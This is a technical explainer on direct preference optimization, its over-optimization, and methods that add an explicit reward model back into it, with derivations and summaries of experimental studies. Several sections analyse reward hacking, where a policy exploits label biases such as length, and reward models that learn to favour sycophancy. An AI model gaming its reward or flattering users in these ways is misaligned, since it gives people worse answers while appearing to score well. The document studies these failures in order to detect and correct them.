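# Adding an explicit reward model back into direct preference optimization

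## How DPO works and how it over-optimizes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO replaces both steps with a single supervised loss on the comparison data.

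In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that DPO spread among open-model developers in the autumn of 2023, once people had found data and settings that worked. It is still in use, and he lists Olmo 3 (November 2025) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) among the models whose training includes it. He judges that DPO produces a solid model, but not the best one.

Since 2024, several groups have added an explicit reward model back into DPO. They train one or more reward models and then train the language model to match their scores, still on a fixed dataset and without reinforcement learning. The reason for doing so is a weakness in DPO that becomes clear from deriving its loss and finding where that loss is smallest.

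### Preference pairs and the reward behind them

Each item in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To get from such pairs to a score, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives every response a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two rewards:

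p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. No finite difference gives 100%. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, since they depend only on reward differences.

An explicit reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra output layer that returns one number. Developers train it by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, which maximizes the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry assumption.

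The second stage of RLHF then trains the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the model in training is the policy, written π(y|x). The reference policy π₀(y|x) is a fixed model, usually the starting point after supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E averages over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over those same responses; it is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of drifting. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

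### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF climbs this objective by sampling responses and scoring them. The objective also has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. For a single prompt, both terms fit into one average, E[r − β log(π/π₀)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

E[log π(y|x) − log(π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and a second distribution, except that the quantity π₀ · exp(r/β) does not sum to one. The remedy is to divide it by its own sum over all responses, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), called the partition function. The expression becomes KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log Z(x), with

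πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on π, so we only need to minimize the divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore πᵣ, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then normalized.

As a recipe this is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

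r(x, y) = β log(πᵣ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the term cancels in the subtraction. Writing the trainable policy π in place of πᵣ and taking the negative log-probability of the recorded choice gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))

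The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), called the implicit reward, replaces the reward, and the difference inside the σ is the pair's implicit reward margin. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution loses no generality in principle. Two rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of such rewards contains exactly one of the implicit form.

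Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a weight of β times σ(−margin). The σ factor is one half when the margin is zero, close to one when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, and close to but never exactly zero when the margin is large. In the DPO paper's experiments, removing this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

DPO did well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for an RLHF policy at its best setting. In the dialogue experiment, however, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and the paper ends by raising over-optimization as a possible explanation.

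### A minimum at infinity

The derivation is exact when the true preference probabilities can be recovered from the data. Suppose four annotators compare the same two responses and three choose the first. The average loss over their labels is lowest where σ(margin) = 0.75, at a margin of about 1.1. Beyond that point, a larger margin raises the loss on the dissenting label by more than it lowers the loss on the other three. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed frequency for the chosen response is 100%. No finite margin can produce that probability, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows.

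Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. An optimizer can then set each pair's margin independently of the others. It follows that at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for every β above zero, the ratio π(y⁺)π₀(y⁻) / (π(y⁻)π₀(y⁺)) is infinite for every pair (Proposition 1).

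Corollary 1 expresses this in terms of probabilities. The reference probabilities are fixed and lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the infinite ratio has to come from the policy. Since π(y⁺) cannot exceed 1, π(y⁻) must go to zero. The preferred response only needs a probability above zero. Any policy that gives the rejected responses zero probability and each preferred response some nonzero probability is therefore a global minimizer, even if almost all of its probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the dataset.

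In DPO, β does not prevent this, although it is meant to keep the policy near the reference and does so in the RLHF objective. The reward in RLHF is fixed, so β determines where the optimal policy lies. If the reward of one response exceeds that of another by 2, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between them by e^(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. In DPO the implicit reward can grow with the policy, and β only affects how far the policy must move to lower the loss by a given amount. At β = 1, a thousandfold change in the odds brings the loss on a pair down to 0.001. At β = 0.1 the same change leaves the loss at 0.41, so the updates continue. A large β therefore makes the updates fade while the policy is still close to the reference, but, as Fisch and colleagues put it, "it cannot alter the final destination". Lambert describes the final distance from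 the reference as fixed by the dataset and β together. That fits the theory only where labels conflict enough to give finite margins, or where training stops early, as it does in practice.

The proof assumes one free parameter per response. Fisch and colleagues argue that this setting is closer to reality than it looks, because policies have billions of parameters and datasets have one or a few labels per pair. The proof shows that bad minima exist, but not that training reaches them. Real models share parameters across responses, which might rule out some of these minima.

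A second case in the same paper, a bag-of-words model, suggests that sharing can also do harm. In this model, a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs. If "the cat sat" is the winner and "the dog sat" is the loser, the shared words cancel, so DPO raises the weight of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". An upper bound on the winner's probability falls with each training step, and probability moves to the string with the most of the favoured word, "cat cat cat". The winner declines faster when the two responses are more alike. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because stopping in time for similar pairs is too early for dissimilar ones. Language models are not bags of words, but Lambert shows the milder symptom in a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen response drifts down.

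### An example with three responses

An example with one prompt and three possible responses is enough to show the problem. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset has one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second, and β is 1. Because the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, the DPO loss reduces to log(1 + π(second)/π(first)).

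| Policy | First | Second | Third | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| Modest improvement | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.134 |
| Strong preference for the winner | 0.7992 | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0.0010 |
| Winner abandoned | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998999 | 0.0010 |

The last two policies have the same loss to four decimal places, but one produces the winner four times in five, while the other produces it once in a thousand tries and otherwise gives a response that nobody has compared with anything. The second policy's loss is also less than a hundredth of the modest improvement's. This is possible because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities, so the third can take any share without affecting it.

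In the last row, the implicit rewards are −6.0 for the first response, −12.9 for the second and +1.6 for the third. The compared pair is in the right order, with a comfortable margin of 6.9. But the third response's implicit reward is 7.6 points higher than the first's, although no label supports ranking it higher.

With β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, the second response would need a probability of about 10⁻³³ for the same loss. A probability that small is absurd when there are only three possible responses, but it is ordinary for real text, where a 50-token response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵ if each token has a probability of 20%.

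Even when the best margin is finite, DPO's loss can fail to determine the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case in which the dataset holds two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The best margin is now zero, but a policy that gives the three responses probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimizes the loss, and so, in the limit, does one that gives them (0, 0, 1). More generally, the paper argues that a dataset covers a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so many policies have the same loss on it. This matters for the hybrids because a finite target for each pair's margin removes the pull towards infinity but doesn't determine how much total probability the pair should have.

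### The 2024 measurements

The same paper measured how much these effects matter in training actual language models. It tested DPO and two related methods that put a different penalty on the same margin. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss around a fixed target margin, and SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin passes a threshold. The models were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each trained for one pass over about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for every combination of loss and size. The authors also saved four checkpoints during training. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

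Under all three losses, win rates rise and then fall as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows. Perhaps more surprisingly, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with small β peaked within the first quarter of the single training pass, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Overfitting through repetition cannot explain this, because the model had not yet seen any example twice.

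Over-optimization depended on both model size and loss. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from the reference and over-optimized almost immediately. The largest model over-optimized less, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. This is some evidence that finite targets help, since IPO is the only one of the three losses that penalizes a margin for being too large. But IPO runs also stayed closer to the reference at the same β, which could also explain the result.

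The paper fitted the humps with a curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which had measured the effect systematically in RLHF. The curve is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the decline than for a shared mechanism.

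A moderate fall in the probability of preferred responses is compatible with progress, and may be part of it, even though the theory above makes such a fall look like a defect. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against a measure of the fall, they found the same hump: quality at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only beyond some point. Training statistics were also poor guides to quality. For a given model size, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had any clear relation to the win rate.

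The missing probability cannot be observed directly with real text, so the paper uses a small decision tree in which every sequence can be listed. A recurrent network was trained on three demonstrations and a single preference. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs differed widely in where it went. IPO's finite target did not prevent this, which agrees with the example of the contradictory labels.

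These experiments date from 2024 and used models that are small by present standards. Over-optimization appeared again in supplementary runs on a newer 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dialogue dataset, even though the trend with model size might suggest that the problem goes away. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also reports that DPO win rates rose and then fell over successive epochs.

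### Over-optimization and reward hacking

Over-optimization occurs when the training objective keeps improving during training while true quality falls. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which the policy scores well by exploiting errors in the reward or the preference data instead of giving better responses. It helps to distinguish the two terms, which writers on the subject often use interchangeably.

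Over-optimization is easiest to see in RLHF, because the reward model is separate from the policy. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the stand-in's score rose, levelled off and fell. The gap between the two curves measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy. Adding a KL penalty, which plays a role similar to β in DPO, did not improve the trade-off between drift from the starting policy and the stand-in's score in their setup. It acted much like early stopping, although they warn that this may depend on the hyperparameters.

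DPO has no separate score for the policy to exploit, because its implicit reward is a function of the policy and changes with every update. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call hacking "not well-defined" for this family of methods. The word could still reasonably refer to two things.

One way DPO over-optimizes is by exploiting regularities in the preference labels. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, length predicts which answer wins, and DPO can widen its margins by making the policy verbose. The 2024 study tested for this by regressing the implicit reward on response length. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the hump, so length cannot be the only regularity being exploited. Such exploitation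 counts as reward hacking in the sense used here, with the preference data as the faulty reward.

The other case is the drift in the three-response example, where the policy moves to text that no label marked as preferred. The one comparison was correct, so the data contains no error to exploit, but the loss doesn't determine how the policy treats other responses. "Over-optimization" seems a better name for this case, and reserving "hacking" for the first is useful because the two need different repairs. An explicit reward model trained on the same length-biased labels will probably learn the same bias and pass it on to the policy. It has a better chance of preventing the drift because it can score the third response.

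### What an explicit reward could restore

The first benefit of adding a reward model is a finite training target. The model assigns each response a finite reward, so the margin between two responses is finite and the corresponding Bradley-Terry probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the pair's single label was. Fisch and colleagues analysed one pair with the winner's probability held fixed. A policy trained to match the reward model's margin gives the loser a definite probability above zero, whereas DPO would drive it to zero. β also controls how far the policy moves again, because the log-odds must change by exactly the reward difference divided by β. Fisch and colleagues treat IPO as a special case of this matching, with the same finite target for every pair. A reward model can instead set a wide margin for a clear win and a narrow one for a close call.

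The reward model learns from the same single labels as DPO, with a loss of the same form, and that loss also has its minimum at an infinite margin. The policy's target is finite because developers regularize the reward model or stop training it, and then freeze it. The policy then trains towards a fixed number, however long the run. So the gain comes from separating reward modeling from policy training, which DPO merges, and it depends on how well developers train the reward model.

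Training toward a finite margin also doesn't stop the preferred response from losing probability if the policy trains only on the original pair. Suppose a reward model gives the three responses scores of 2, 0 and 0. Matching the margin between the first two fixes their ratio at about 7.4 to 1, but a policy can satisfy that while putting 99.9% of its probability on the third. Adding a pair that includes the third response, which needs a score but no human label, fixes every ratio, so the only policy that fits gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06. An explicit reward model therefore helps most when it scores responses beyond the labelled pairs, or when another term in the loss keeps the policy near the reference.

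Second, an explicit reward model provides a score that is separate from the policy. Developers can test the score on held-out comparisons before training the policy, measure how strongly it correlates with response length, and check how it rates unusual responses. Barla and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO both treat the estimated reward as exact. DPO also has no separate estimate to discount. With explicit rewards, developers can be more conservative by training several models on different parts of the data and trusting a high score only where the models agree. Some precaution of this kind seems necessary, because the proxies in the experiments of Gao and colleagues were also explicit reward models, and optimizing against them still led to over-optimization.

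## Training and testing the reward model

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same network. A language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and its final layer (the head) converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, a token being a word or part of one. To build a reward model, developers replace this head with a linear one that returns a single number:

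r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h is the hidden representation after the last token of the response, and u is a list of learned weights. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, h has 2,048 entries, so the new head has 2,048 weights, compared with about 103 million in the head it replaces. Developers usually train the whole network along with u.

DPO's implicit reward keeps the language model's original output head and sums its log-probability ratios over the tokens. An explicit reward model can use the same network, dataset and Bradley-Terry loss, and differ only in how it computes the score.

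### What a second model can add

It isn't obvious that training a reward model first should help, because DPO already trains on the preference pairs that the reward model would be fitted to. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, express this objection using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a model fitted to the pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do.

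But the inequality only limits what an ideal learner could extract. In practice, many functions fit the pairs but differ on responses outside the dataset, and which one training produces depends on the architecture and the optimizer. A reward model can help if its form leads training to a function that extrapolates better, which experiments can test. The objection also doesn't apply if the reward model learns from additional comparisons or starts from a stronger pretrained network, since both add information that the policy lacks.

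### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher reward. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training sets: the human-labelled dialogues of HH-RLHF, user votes from Chatbot Arena, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on pairs from five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on its own dataset, effectively a tie, and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets.

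Two more settings tested changes in prompts and responses separately. The first changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles. The second kept the same prompts but used responses from newer Llama 3 models. Across all five settings, the implicit reward was about 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

Testing only on HH-RLHF, the training dataset, would not have shown that the implicit reward models did worse than the explicit ones on other datasets. The two Gemma-2B models trained on HH-RLHF both scored 70.8% on it, but on the other datasets the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implicit model 59.7%. With Gemma-7B, the implicit model was 3.6 points ahead on HH-RLHF and 2 points behind on the other datasets.

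The three-point gap is modest, and both kinds of model lost more accuracy than that from the shift itself. The explicit Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 77.5% to 65.6%. The ranking also has exceptions, such as the Gemma-2B models trained on Arena votes, where the implicit model beat the explicit one by 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench, a standard collection of tests for reward models. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, since Lin and colleagues searched for good settings for each type, although they selected them by accuracy on familiar data. The gap also carried over to policies when they used each reward to label fresh responses for two more rounds of DPO. Win rates against GPT-4 were 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

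### Rewards that depend on wording

A DPO policy can learn to recognize good answers, as an explicit reward model does, without learning the harder task of writing them, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. A response's implicit reward rises only if the policy makes that response more likely, but the response can still remain very unlikely. If we multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β) and normalize, every correct response has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, while the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so a policy that used to solve a problem once in a trillion attempts would rank every correct solution above every incorrect one and still solve the problem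 no more than once in 45 million attempts.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 pairs, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the implicit model never generated a valid route.

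Their own explanation comes from working out what a single training step does to the reward of some other response y′. Suppose that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. Leaving the prompts out of the notation, a step on the pair (y⁺, y⁻) changes the explicit reward of y′ by

Δr(y′) = η · g · h(y′) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets the pair right. The reward of y′ rises if its representation aligns better with the winner's than with the loser's. Pretrained models tend to represent similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of the winner gains too, even if it has no words in common with it.

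For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in y′ with a token in y⁺ or y⁻. Each term again contains the similarity of two representations, but multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens themselves. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. When they differ it can be negative, and it probably will be if each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of "yes" after "my answer is" lowers the probability of "sure". A good paraphrase of the preferred response can therefore lose reward because it uses likely alternatives to the preferred tokens.

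In the extreme case of one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, however long it trains. Training changes the probabilities of both tokens by the same factor, so their reward difference stays at zero. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses in the training data also separates them in the new pairs.

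These proofs rest on strong assumptions, so the experiments, which let every parameter change, matter more. The simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit models rank nearly all the paraphrases in the wrong order.

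A more realistic experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 math pairs. For some tests, GPT-4.1 reworded or translated the chat responses.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
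| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models do better under rewording, as the theory predicts. But the implicit models are ten points ahead when the training data is chat and the test is math and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. This conflicts with the earlier study, in which Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B models on UltraFeedback and measured 83.0% for the explicit model and 71.7% for the implicit one on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which also covers math and code. They trained on around 100,000 pairs instead of 2,000, which may explain the difference. It may also explain why they found no gap on familiar data, since held-out responses are less likely to contain unfamiliar wording when the training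 set is large. The evidence therefore favors explicit models under rewording, but it doesn't settle which kind does better in a new domain.

### Matching probabilities and memorizing noise

In reward distillation, the policy learns to match the reward model's margins, so the reward model must get the size of each margin right as well as the order of the responses. Researchers can't check the margins directly on human data, because nobody knows the true probability that people would prefer one response to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a setting in which these probabilities are known. They trained a "golden" reward model, based on Mistral-7B, on HH-RLHF dialogues and used it to relabel the pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. Then they trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same Pythia checkpoints, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

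The explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones on the validation pairs. The researchers also sampled between 2 and 16 responses to each test prompt and had each model pick the best and the worst. The explicit model chose correctly more often for every number of responses. This test is closer to how a reward model is used when scoring responses beyond the labelled pairs.

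The setting favours the explicit form somewhat, since the golden model is also an explicit reward model. The main text describes equal learning rates, but the appendix lists a rate ten times higher for the explicit model than for the policies, so DPO may have been less thoroughly trained. The formula for the implicit probabilities also leaves out β, which was 0.05 in these experiments. If the calculation left it out too, the implicit margins were twenty times too large and the probabilities far too extreme. This omission would not affect the best-and-worst test, because β does not change rankings.

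A further experiment replaced the training labels with coin flips, leaving only noise to learn. Over three passes through the data, the explicit model's training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for guessing, while DPO's fell almost to zero at every β tested. On validation pairs with the original labels, the explicit model remained at chance level, but DPO's loss rose substantially because its predictions had become confident without any basis. Real preference data also contains mistaken labels, and this result suggests that DPO is more prone to memorizing them than the explicit model.

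The explicit model's failure to fit random labels does not show that explicit models cannot memorize. Razin and colleagues' explicit models reached over 99% accuracy on their 2,000 real training pairs in five passes. Random labels are harder to fit than real ones, and a longer run or a different learning rate might have let the explicit model fit them too.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gap. Let F be a finite set of candidate preference functions that includes the true one, and choose the candidate that makes the n recorded comparisons most likely. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

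average squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ) / n

The Hellinger distance measures how far the chosen candidate's probabilities are from the true ones, and its square lies between 0 and 2 here. The bound holds because a wrong candidate can beat the true one only by chance in the sample. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with n, but grows with the number of candidates in the set. The researchers argue that the implicit form has a looser bound because it corresponds to a larger set, citing the size of its head and the coin-flip experiment.

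This is suggestive at best. Real networks have continuous parameters, and counting even a small part of them makes the bound useless. If only the 2,048 weights of the explicit head could vary, each stored in 16 bits, the bound for the controlled experiment's 4,700 training prompts would be about 10, but the quantity it limits can never exceed 2. A looser upper bound also doesn't imply a larger error. And the theorem assumes that the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so it cannot explain the drop on unfamiliar datasets.

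### Choosing the size, data and scale

A separate reward model need not be the same size as the policy, as Fisch and colleagues point out, which gives developers a choice that DPO doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes reward models ranging from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that larger ones generally generalize better. Developers can therefore use a large reward model to train a small policy. But a larger reward model doesn't correct faults in the labels, and may only learn them more precisely.

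Additional preference data is the most direct way to add information if it reflects the same preferences, but often it doesn't. The explicit Gemma-2B model that Lin and colleagues trained on Arena votes was right on 74.1% of held-out Arena pairs but only 54.2% of HH-RLHF pairs, where chance is 50%. Recent models still do poorly on varied preferences. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests this, the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, but picked the right response from a larger set only 49.2% of the time. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 model scored 55.4% and 31.1% on the same tasks, though the comparison is weak because the models' training data differed.

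Developers also have to keep the reward model's own margins finite, and the simplest way is to stop training early. In the search by Lin and colleagues, one pass over the data gave the best explicit model, with 81.4% validation accuracy, while two passes at twice the learning rate gave 80.0%. Developers can also add a penalty. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded judgments instead of wins and losses, found that rewards grew to extreme values unless a penalty kept them bounded.

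*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) adds the term λ(r⁺ + r⁻)² to the Bradley-Terry loss, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. This centres the rewards on zero, which makes them easier to read, but it does not limit the margin between them. Rewards of 100 and −100, for example, incur no penalty. Policy training uses only the margin, so this term alone does not give the policy a sensible finite target.

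Accuracy tests can't detect a wrong scale either. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves all rankings unchanged, but it raises a margin of 1 to 10 and the corresponding probability from 73% to 99.995%. This affects the policy in the same way as dividing β by ten. Developers therefore need to check calibration. Responses that the model gives an 80% chance of winning should win about 80% of the time.

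An accurate model can do badly on this check. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a language model supplied the true preferences, so they no longer followed the Bradley-Terry form. The explicit model was 82.4% accurate, but its calibration error, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.24. Two models prompted or trained to act as judges did worse, with errors of 0.46 and 0.32. Still, a gap of 24 percentage points is large for probabilities that will serve as training targets. If the model is uniformly overconfident, dividing all its rewards by a constant chosen on held-out pairs will reduce the error without changing the rankings.

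### Biases in the labels

A well-fitted reward model reproduces the preferences in its labels, including ones that nobody intended. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Google's Gemma model choose between responses according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It then fitted a reward model that scores responses as a weighted sum of named traits, and the weight on sycophancy came out positive. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

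A reward model with such a bias can score well on an ordinary held-out test. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a sycophantic opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses in HH-RLHF and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did so independently, the phrase appears only in the preferred response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. A model that judged responses only by the phrase, and guessed on the remaining pairs, would be right 80% of the time on held-out data with the same flaw. The explicit models of Lin and colleagues, trained on the original labels, reached only 71% to 72% on their HH-RLHF test, so a developer comparing the two scores would choose the model that only detects the phrase.

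The researchers avoid this trap in their own test by adding the phrase to 30% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The phrase then doesn't predict which response is preferred, so a model that relies on it falls to 50% accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) runs a similar check by planting "Yes, you are right." in part of its training data and testing the models adversarially. Developers can test for length bias in a similar way by comparing good and bad responses of equal length. They can't assume that the bias favours long answers, because the standard reward models in the causal-representation experiments scored longer math solutions lower.

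If a reward model fails such a test and has a separate weight for sycophancy, forcing that weight to be negative may be enough to repair it. A standard reward model has no such weight, and *One Bias After Another* lists sycophancy among the biases that are hard to fix with simple linear corrections. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization pressure, so a repaired model needs to be tested again for biases it did not show before.

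## Choosing a loss that transfers the reward to the policy

Once developers have trained and tested a reward model, they freeze it and score both responses in every training pair. They store the difference in reward,

m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

alongside the pair, and the reward model's work is done. Policy training then runs much as in DPO. At each step, the training code computes the policy's implicit reward margin z, the quantity inside the σ of the DPO loss with y₁ and y₂ in place of y⁺ and y⁻, and the optimizer adjusts the policy to bring z closer to m. Fisch and colleagues note that the scoring happens only once, runs in parallel over the dataset, and is much faster than generating responses.

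The pairs don't need labels at this stage, because swapping the two responses flips the signs of m and z without changing the distance between them. If the reward model scores y₂ higher, m is negative. Developers can reuse the original preference pairs or score newly sampled responses that no annotator has seen. They still have to decide how to penalize a gap between z and m, and whether to keep using the annotator's label.

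### Squared error on the margin

The simplest loss follows directly from the derivation of DPO, in which subtracting one reward from the other cancels the partition function and leaves m = z for the optimal policy. DPO substitutes the policy for the reward at this point, so the reward disappears. Distilled DPO (d-DPO), the method of Fisch and colleagues, keeps the reward and penalizes any violation of the equation:

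L = E[(m − z)²]

For a single pair, the derivative of this loss with respect to z is 2(z − m). A gradient step on the policy's parameters therefore moves in the direction

−2β(z − m) · (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x))

The step makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely when the margin is below its target, and does the opposite when the margin is above it. DPO's update contains the same bracketed term, but the factor multiplying it never changes sign.

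Two other groups arrived at this loss independently. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the earlier version, value-based calibration, which also trains offline. The method samples several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, scores them all, and trains on every pair. Its target is m/s(x), where s(x) is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/(β · s(x))) and normalizes, so the penalty for drifting from the reference is in effect larger for prompts with widely spread scores.

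This normalization removes the scale problem from the previous section, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies s(x) by ten. However, it exaggerates small differences on prompts where all the responses are about equally good. If s(x) is 0.1 and two responses differ by 0.1, the reward model gives the better one a 52% chance of winning, but the normalized target is a margin of 1, which corresponds to 73%.

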